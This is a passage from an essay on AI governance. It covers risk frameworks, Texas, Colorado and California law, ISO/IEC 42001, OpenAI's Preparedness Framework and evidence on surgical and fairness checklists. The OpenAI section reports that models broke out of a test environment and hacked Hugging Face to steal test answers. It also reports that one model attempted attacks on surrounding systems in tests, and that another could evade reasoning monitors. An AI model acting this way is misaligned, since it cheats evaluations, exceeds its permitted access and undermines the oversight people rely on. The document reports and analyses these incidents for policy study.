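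Rewarding companies for testing is sensible, since a company that fears what it might find has a reason not to test. But the defence changes how people use the profile. NIST offered 200 actions for companies to choose from, and the Act does not specify how many, or which ones, a company must take to comply substantially. A cautious lawyer would review them all and write down a reason for each one the company skipped. This could expose a careless omission, such as the missing check for dropped qualifications. It could also take weeks of engineers' time away from the few risks that matter for their product, and it would turn the profile into a checklist, which NIST said its Playbook was not.

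The note about English CVs was written for the next engineer, but a court could read it as an admission that the company knew of a gap. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a system's metrics and known limitations. Companies therefore have reason to keep careful records, but also to word them less frankly.

The defence refers to the most recent version of the profile, so it stays current as NIST updates the profile. But this also lets NIST, or whoever directs it, change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI framework. A similar revision to the profile would change what a Texas defendant has to show.

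The defence also fits the Act's bans poorly. If the hiring company's software rejected people with foreign qualifications more often, though nobody intended it, following a risk framework might help the company notice and fix this. But under the Texas Act, a worse outcome for one group is not enough by itself to prove intent, so the company might have had little liability even without the defence.

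Colorado tried a broader version in its AI Act of 2024, which would have required companies that use high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme. It would also have offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Morrison Foerster (2026) explained that the Act will never take effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the start date. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the two laws and shows no governance duty in the new one to replace the old law's impact assessments and risk-management programmes.

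According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Colorado's new AI law requires transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Enforcement may start later because, according to LawFuel, a court stay resulting from the AI company xAI's challenge to the old law also covers the new one.

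Frameworks may still carry some legal weight in Colorado. Goodwin predicts in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) that businesses will continue to use them to show that they took reasonable care. That could persuade a judge, but a company can no longer count on it as it could have under the 2024 Act.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international management-system standard. Certification applies to an organisation's processes, not to any particular product. The organisation decides which of its activities to include, sets a policy and objectives for AI, assesses the risks and possible effects on people, and chooses controls. It must explain in writing why it has left out any control in the standard's annex. It also audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An outside certification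 body then samples records and interviews staff to check that the processes exist and that people follow them.

As with EN 18286, a company could do all of this well and still judge its applicant-ranking software by overall accuracy. The auditor would check that the right manager had approved the metric, but would not have to decide whether turning away three in ten suitable applicants is acceptable.

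The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to each system separately, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a particular system meets them. The certificate might not even cover the team that built the ranking software, since the company chose the scope. It also brings no presumption of conformity, because the Official Journal has cited EN 18286 for quality management and not ISO/IEC 42001.

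A certificate is still useful because most customers can't check for themselves whether a company has a procedure for retesting its software after an update. A company without one will probably fail to notice when its software gets worse. But customers should also read the certificate's scope and ask for the test results.

### From a cyberattack threshold to a release

Developers of the most capable models also publish safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because in 2026 a model reached the framework's highest risk level for the first time. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

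Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

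OpenAI first runs automated tests, which its framework describes as proxies. It sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. It can then order "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group uses "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine whether the model has crossed the threshold.

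In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several outside experts thought the models had reached Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that they had on a plain reading, but said this could be disputed because it was unclear whether the attack showed exploits of every severity. His doubt affects only the first of the two ways to reach Critical. The second depends on how new the attack was and how well protected Hugging Face was, and OpenAI's framework does not define either.

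OpenAI was more cautious about its next model, Astra, which had no part in the breach. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the test material during training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

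This is a good example of how to handle a proxy. When the benchmark became unreliable, OpenAI replaced it and then had experts observe the dangerous ability directly. Someone still had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system counted as success against "many" critical systems.

The commitment to halt left more to interpretation. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest run on hold until 28 August, and stopped Astra work that did not meet new security requirements. Other work continued, including smaller training runs. The commitment applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI sets the standard for adequacy, so whether these steps met the commitment depends on when it had specified them. Its framework gives examples of safeguards for the High level but none specifically for Critical. In April 2025,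 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest published, although OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Before release, a model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had filters and monitoring behind the model's own refusals. In tests designed to draw the models into attacking surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol attempted such attacks 56% of the time and Astra never did.

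However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when instructed to. The framework has no formula for weighing a higher refusal rate against weaker monitoring. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, initially limiting access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

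OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes such decisions and appoints the members of the advisory group. The group can recommend against a release but cannot block it. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

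The process clearly affected engineering work. OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But OpenAI attributed the changes to both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra results, so it's hard to tell how many of them the company would have made because of the threshold alone.

OpenAI has kept adding to its process since then. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and further safeguards for public release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety arguments before the largest training runs continue. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four outside groups, including Apollo Research and METR,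 had begun to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This may make the evidence more independent, although OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

### What California makes enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things:

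- the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and how it assesses them
- the measures it takes to reduce those risks, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use
- its use of outside assessors and of national and international standards
- its protection of unreleased models against theft, its response to safety incidents and its internal governance

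The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It does not set a threshold for dangerous capabilities, choose a test or specify how safe a model must be. No official has to approve a developer's framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as departing from the framework or making misleading statements about compliance with it.

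An early dispute shows how much then depends on wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the required safeguards against deceptive behavior and sabotage of safety work. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model combined strong cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to act for long periods without human direction. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

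The Preparedness Framework's list of safeguards for the High level includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. That condition appears in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk. The Midas Project therefore has the stronger argument from the wording, but OpenAI has a reasonable one from the safeguard's purpose, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to cause the harm.

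A vaguer commitment would have been harder to break, which gives companies a reason to be vague. Outsiders can tell when a developer has broken a promise to use a specific safeguard at a specific level, but probably not when it promised only "appropriate" measures. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complained that companies write the standards by which others grade them. The group is a party to the dispute, but companies do write those standards under SB 53.

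In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for legal purposes. It applies relevant parts of the company's approach to SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, while the older Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). A promise found only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce as part of the framework that SB 53 requires, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply.

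OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework, among other sources. That claim is much weaker than "substantially complies", and an outsider would struggle to disprove it. The document's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal use where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's choice of cases determines whether the processes would cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

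## The case for checklists and standards

Terms like "sufficiently transparent" and "appropriate" are too vague to build or test against, so someone has to define them precisely before the software ships. Without a standard, the person who does this will often be an engineer working alone and close to a deadline. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem with the ethical principles that organisations publish, which are too abstract to put into practice easily.

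A list also stops people forgetting steps they already know. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who wrote *The Checklist Manifesto*, is the best-known advocate of checklists for this purpose. Skilled people may need the help as much as beginners do. In *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), an interview published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the former surgeon recalled preparing for operations he rarely performed. The night before, he wrote the steps on a card and memorised them. He then tried to remember them in the operating room, and it never occurred to him to pin the card to the wall.

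Fixed criteria also help outsiders. If one seller of hiring software reports its overall accuracy and a rival reports its recall, a customer can't tell which product is better. Without the reproducible tests that the European Commission wants from harmonised standards, a regulator that disputes a company's idea of "appropriate" has little to cite except its own opinion. Specific commitments help campaigners too. The Midas Project could point to particular safeguards that OpenAI had promised for a particular level of risk.

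Small firms arguably have the greatest need for an established way to comply. A large company can pay lawyers to work out what Article 9 of the AI Act requires, but a firm of ten people would often rather follow a standard, especially one that brings a presumption of conformity. A standard only helps, though, if the firm can afford to follow it.

These are good reasons to write a checklist, but they don't show that using one reduces harm. The evidence on that is much better in surgery than in AI.

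### Nineteen items in the operating room

The World Health Organization published guidelines for safe surgery in 2008, and a team led by Gawande turned them into a 19-item checklist. Surgical teams go through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any known allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete.

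Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from a rural one in Tanzania to Toronto General. They first recorded results for several months without the checklist and told each hospital's leader for the project where practice fell short. The hospitals then adapted the checklist to their own routines and taught staff to use it through lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The researchers sent a training video, held calls with the local teams and visited every site.

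Hospitals around the world soon adopted the list. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared results at 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital introduced its checklist and the other beginning three months after.

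| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before the list | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after the list | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement in the eight hospitals, but it could account for both of the small falls in Ontario.

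### Why did Ontario see so little change?

Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don't*, objected that the Ontario study had too few deaths to detect a modest benefit. He was partly right. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the study could have missed a worthwhile improvement. But that range excludes the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, so too few deaths can't fully explain the difference between the two results.

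Gawande also thought the researchers had measured too early. In a programme that trained teams for a day at American veterans' hospitals, deaths took three months to start falling and then kept falling for a year. Urbach and colleagues did try longer and shorter periods, and got similar results.

Gawande's most serious objection was that nobody knew whether Ontario's surgical teams were using the list. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. He pointed to Britain, where hospitals almost universally reported adopting the list, yet observers saw teams follow its critical elements in 9% of cases. *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial in which Leape agreed, writing that "gaming is universal" and that whoever is responsible for the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked.

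Ontario's figures also show a weakness in the argument about comparing firms. Almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance in the first half of 2013, and the lowest reported 91.6%. Although every hospital had answered the same question, a patient choosing between them would have learned almost nothing from the answers.

Replying to critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) complained that few had considered whether the checklist itself was less effective than they believed. Ontario's hospitals had long been required to mark the site of an operation and verify the patient's identity, so several items on the list were not new. Earlier estimates also suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. And because the eight-hospital study had no comparison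 group, improvements attributed to the checklist could have had other causes.

The results from individual hospitals in the 2009 study support both sides. At one of the lower-income hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, while surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the list reminded staff of a step that works. But at one high-income hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Better teamwork might explain that, since the list also introduced briefings that the researchers could not track. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the room did not account for the improvement,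 but this doesn't rule out the wider effect of taking part.

The gap between the two studies also narrows among similar hospitals. In the earlier study's four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could be due to chance. Complications fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%. However, the Ontario study used administrative records, which capture complications less well than the earlier study's trained data collectors did.

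### Later evidence, and the difference training makes

A randomised trial in Norway avoided some of the weaknesses of both studies. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the list to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, so they could compare specialties already using it with those still waiting. Staff were trained with standardised lectures and materials. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team completed all three parts of the list. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this could have been chance.

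The figure for complications leaves out about a quarter of the operations after the checklist was introduced, because teams had skipped some or all of it. This could make the checklist look more effective than it is, since teams are more likely to skip it in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die. A study of five British hospitals, summarised in AHRQ's *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, has the same problem. It found a benefit only in the 62% of cases where teams completed the whole checklist. But when Haugen and colleagues counted every operation, complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points.

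*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticised the Norwegian trial because the mix of operations differed before and after the checklist was introduced. Orthopaedic surgery, for example, made up 33% of operations before and 55% after. The trial's researchers adjusted for specialty, urgency and type of anaesthetic, and the benefit remained. The trial is better evidence than the eight-hospital study, but it covers only two hospitals.

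Hospitals in South Carolina tried the list on a larger scale, through a voluntary twelve-step programme. They adapted the list, tested it in a few operations, and had people watch and coach the surgical teams. According to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% at the state's other 44 hospitals. Hospitals that complete a voluntary twelve-step programme may be better managed than those that don't, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the programme. Ariadne Labs, which Gawande headed, was a partner in the programme and the study.

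The Ontario study only partly supports the idea that checklists work with training and fail when a government orders them. Gawande described its hospitals as having no team training, but 97 of the 101 told the researchers that they had used an educational programme or some other special measure to introduce the list. Ontario did not require formal team training, and nobody independent watched what the teams did. The compliance figures the ministry had asked for were excellent.

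Leape drew a similar lesson. He told AHRQ that the aim was for everyone in the room to feel responsible for safety, which is hard where staff are used to deferring to the surgeon. He praised a project in Michigan that, by his account, eliminated infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) at 68 hospitals. The project required more than sending out a form. Chief executives had to commit themselves in writing, and the teams spent five months on training and data collection before they began.

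Reviews of the research lean in the list's favour but are not conclusive. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All three found fewer deaths and complications with the list, but González Mariño rated confidence in them "critically low" because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and checked for unfavourable studies that had gone unpublished. Most of the underlying studies were also observational. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covered 300 studies, of which only 38% described how teams had gone through the list. In those studies, the benefit to communication and safety culture was clearer than the benefit to patients.

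The surgical checklist probably prevents complications when teams use it properly. Its effect on deaths is less certain, and almost certainly smaller in well-equipped hospitals than the first study suggested. If a company adopts an AI checklist, its records may look like Ontario's whether or not anyone uses the list as intended.

### Checklists for fairness in AI

Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for fairness in AI, because they thought a list not grounded in practitioners' needs could be misused. They concluded that a fairness checklist could turn a company's improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of individual employees who push for fairness. An engineer who wants two more weeks to test a hiring tool on applicants with foreign qualifications is more likely to get them if the company's procedure calls for the test.

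The list can also prompt a team to look for problems they might otherwise miss. In the finished *AI Fairness Checklist*, Madaio and colleagues warn that examining each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several. A company that measured recall separately for women and for applicants with foreign qualifications could overlook a failure that mainly affects women with foreign qualifications.

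The designers also recognised that a procedure alone can't overcome conflicts between values, according to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), which summarises their work. The report says their research questions were how practitioners already handled fairness, what they wanted and feared from a checklist, and how they imagined using one at work. Finding out whether the list leads to fairer systems would take a different kind of study. A company with several product teams could follow the Norwegian design, introduce the list to the teams in random order, and compare how many unfair results each team found and fixed before release.

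In a later paper, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues observed that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or detail a team needs, and studied how practitioners might adapt the fairness checklist to their own work. Hospitals also had to adapt their checklist, but this was easier because operations share steps wherever they take place, such as the sponge count at the end of surgery in both Manila and Seattle. AI products vary more, and a hiring tool and a medical chatbot may have few tests in common.

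### What the defenders concede

Leape strongly supports surgical checklists, but he told AHRQ that a checklist "is not a magic bullet". He sees it as a tool for getting a team to think about safety. The list's best results also came from steps that people already knew worked and could repeat with each patient. Before antibiotics were on any checklist, for example, surgeons had good evidence that well-timed doses prevent infections.

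Checklists suit some AI work. Keeping logs, retesting after an update and installing security patches are known steps that a busy team can forget, and a checklist sets a minimum standard by making them routine. Fairness is only partly suited to a checklist. An item can ensure that the hiring company calculates recall for applicants with foreign qualifications, but it doesn't establish whether 50% for them and 75% for everyone else is acceptable. The company could tick the item and release the software with that gap unchanged.

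## The case against: symbolic compliance and duties that resist measurement

A company might release hiring software with a large gap in recall between groups because it does not care about the gap and wants only a record of having checked. Or it may sincerely want to be fair and find that no item on a list can settle how large a gap is acceptable.

Critics of compliance checklists often fail to separate two objections. The social objection is that organisations have reasons to complete the checklist without changing how they work. The conceptual objection is that some duties depend on judging a particular case, so even an honest company can't turn them into fixed items beforehand. Fines and inspections might solve the social problem, but they wouldn't help an honest company work out what "acceptable" means.

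### Policies that drift away from the work

The social objection draws on a general theory of organisations. Researchers kept finding that daily work did not follow organisations' elaborate departments and procedures. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of these structures because outsiders expect them. A company with a personnel department looks responsible and can fend off a charge of negligence, whether or not the department picks better staff.

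General rules often fit particular cases badly, so these structures can get in the way of the work. An organisation loses support if it drops them, but enforcing them strictly exposes how poorly they match what its staff do. Meyer and Rowan thought most organisations in this position keep the structures but let the work diverge from them, which they called *decoupling*. Managers leave professionals to work unsupervised, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

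Decoupling can happen without dishonesty. People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and Meyer and Rowan thought this trust might even be the most reasonable way to get good work from them. An engineer who approves a colleague's fairness report without reading it may be acting on the same trust.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can prove a car defective more easily than they can judge a high school graduate. Hiring software is also hard to judge, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Ontario's near-perfect surgical checklist figures may be another example of decoupling. But Meyer and Rowan offered a theory with illustrations and did not measure how common decoupling is.

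The accounting scholar Michael Power applied similar reasoning to inspectors in *The Audit Society* (1997), written after auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals and universities. Auditors rarely have the time or expertise to examine the work itself, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who confirms that the right manager approved a metric is checking the control system in this way.

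Power thought auditing could fail in two ways. The audited system may become decoupled from the work, or the audit may *colonise* the work, so that staff begin to favour whatever leaves a good record. Recruiters who ignored the procedure for overriding the software would decouple that procedure from their work. The audit might colonise their work if managers wanted a written reason for every override, because recruiters short of time would then override less often.

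### How a grievance procedure became a legal defence

In *Working Law*, the American sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman (2016) added the courts to this account. She studied civil rights law, and others have since applied her theory to other areas, including corporate privacy work.

Edelman's mechanism starts with a vague statute. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work but does not specify what an employer must do to comply, so personnel managers, lawyers and consultants offer answers. Frank Dobbin, in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of her book, explains that by exaggerating the legal risk, these specialists persuade executives who know little about the details to buy all sorts of compliance measures. Antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures spread until a respectable employer is expected to have them.

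Inside the company, managers then restate the law's aims in their own terms. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, mention diversity programmes that put differences in dress style alongside race and treat racism as a clash of personalities. A company can run such a programme enthusiastically without ever examining whom it promotes.

The structures then affect disputes. According to Dobbin, Edelman's review of psychological research suggests that employees who see an equal opportunity notice become less likely to spot discrimination. In her own data, lawyers advise employees to drop their cases when the employer points to a diversity programme, even a sham one. If a case goes ahead, the employer's lawyers present the structures as proof of good intentions.

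As judges repeatedly encounter this defence, they at first mention grievance procedures occasionally, then treat them as relevant, and eventually some accept them as evidence of compliance. In two decisions in 1998, the Supreme Court recognised such procedures as a defence in certain harassment cases. Employers learn that the procedures help them in court, so they have a reason to keep them and little reason to check whether they work in practice. Edelman called the whole process *legal endogeneity*, because regulated organisations help to determine what the law means.

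*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay that applies her theory to financial regulation, identifies three contributing factors: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. All three apply to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Texas has arguably skipped several steps in the process she describes, because its legislature made substantial compliance with a risk framework part of a defence before any judge had to consider the idea.

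### What judges did with the structures

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory's claims about courts on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training in the method coded whether judges mentioned each of 45 types of structure, considered it relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, or deferred to it. A judge counted as deferring if they treated the structure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not.

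Krieger and colleagues describe a 1984 case in which an appeals court held it against a dismissed hospital worker that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In another of their examples, from 2000, the company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the company, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

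Deference became more common over time. In the district courts, where cases begin, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the researchers found none before 1980, but it appeared in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s.

Krieger and colleagues then used the same sample to see who won. For each structure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning any part of the case fell by about two thirds. This drop was nearly as large as the one seen when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate.

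The opinions can't show whether deference led judges to side with employers or only helped them justify a decision they had already made. Krieger and colleagues doubted that such justification fully explained the link between deference and rulings for employers. The link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked for judgment without a trial in intentional discrimination cases, even though judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour when ruling on such requests.

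A more important limit for the social objection is that the study can't show how many of the structures were empty, because nobody knows how many of the winning employers had discriminated. It is still good evidence that many judges did not check the structures. When judges did check and found a structure inadequate, employees were far more likely to win.

### Some of the structures worked

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) examined the separate empirical question of whether the structures were empty, using data on 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They combined employers' annual workforce reports to the government with a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven common diversity measures. They then compared each workplace before and after adoption, controlling for changes in the economy, the local labour market and the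 company.

The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. A dash means the researchers found no statistically clear change.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
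| Diversity ratings for managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | – | +24% | – |

The measures in the first three rows make a particular person or group responsible for progress. An affirmative action plan, for instance, requires the employer to compare its workforce with the labour market every year, set goals and assign someone to pursue them. With training, managers only have to attend. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces had adopted training, but only 19% had a committee and 11% had diversity staff.

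Affirmative action plans are also formal documents that the government requires from its contractors, and their modest success counts against the view that visible structures are always symbolic. Dobbin accepts that symbolic measures sometimes promote opportunity, but argues that they survive because of "evidence that they work in court".

The same measure could also have different effects depending on government oversight. Training was followed by lower odds for white and black women at employers without government contracts, but by higher odds for white women and black men at contractors, which were subject to federal affirmative action rules. Federal compliance reviews raised the odds by about 8% for both white women and black men, and discrimination lawsuits were followed by gains for white women, black women and black men. Winning a government contract did not by itself increase diversity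 among managers. Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, note that early studies had also found gains for black workers after government reviews.

The gains were small in absolute terms. A diversity committee raised black women's share of managers from about 1.4% to 1.8%. The data also grouped all managers above first-line supervisors together, so they can't show whether anyone reached the top. Employers chose which measures to adopt, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the results, although Kalev and colleagues ran several checks for this.

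For an AI company, the nearest equivalent of a diversity committee might be a team that reviews recall for every group each quarter and has the authority to delay a release. The results give some reason to prefer such a team to another course on algorithmic bias, but they don't establish how small the gap in recall between groups has to be.

### Rules that run out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why a rule can leave such questions open even when everyone wants to follow it. His example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of settled cases, surrounded by cases where someone must decide whether the word applies. Hart called this *open texture*.

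Hart gave two reasons for this. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't settled what they want in cases they didn't imagine. The people who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet had never weighed quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. Tightening the definition in advance doesn't help much. A ban on everything with wheels would be easy to apply, but it would also keep out wheelchairs.

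He still thought rules were useful, because most cases fall within the core. Where cases vary too much, he noted, legislators may deliberately set a general standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system of work", and leave a specialised body to develop more specific rules. The AI Act also sets general standards, but it leaves much of the detail to standards committees and the companies themselves. Its minimum requirements for the contents of a biometric log are clear in nearly every case, but whether a risk is "acceptable" almost always has to be decided case by case.

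### Can software test for discrimination?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell applied this kind of argument to discrimination law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). European law prohibits an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a justified way of pursuing a legitimate aim. A court has to decide whom to compare, how much disadvantage is too much and whether the justification is good enough. Wachter and her colleagues reviewed decisions of the European Court of Justice and national courts and found that the standards of evidence varied with the context. They call the underlying idea "contextual equality" and argue that a fixed metric for automatically detecting discrimination would fit badly with law that depends so much on judges' interpretation.

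They nevertheless propose a statistic, *conditional demographic disparity*. Suppose the hiring software sorts applicants for two kinds of job. There is a demographic disparity if women make up a larger share of the applicants it rejects than of those it puts through. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some further attribute, such as the job they applied for.

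| Job | Women put through | Men put through | Women rejected | Men rejected | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Marketing | 60 | 40 | 240 | 160 | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 110 | 240 | 290 | 360 | 31% | 45% |

Across all the jobs, women make up 45% of rejected applicants but only 31% of successful ones. Within each job, the disparity disappears. More women applied for the marketing jobs, where the software rejected four in five applicants of either sex.

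An engineer can automate both calculations, but someone has to decide which one matters. Separating the jobs looks reasonable if applicants chose freely between them, but much less reasonable if the company advertised its engineering jobs mainly to men. Separating applicants by whether they had ever taken a career break would be even harder to defend, because women take more breaks to care for children, and the comparison could hide the disadvantage the law is meant to catch.

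Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell offer the statistic as a minimum standard of evidence for identifying potentially illegal disparities. Unlike the American four-fifths rule, it has no cut-off below which a company can assume a disparity is acceptable. Their claim is therefore narrower than their title suggests, because they accept that software can produce much of the evidence about fairness, though a court still has to interpret it.

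Leaving a question to judges protects people only if the judges examine it. In Edelman's research, judges in about a third of opinions by the end of the 1990s had accepted at least one compliance structure without examining it. A crude numerical rule might sometimes protect an applicant better than a judge who doesn't look at the question. Case-by-case decisions are also expensive, and a company that screens thousands of people a day can't consult a court before each release.

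### Value choices in a technical standard

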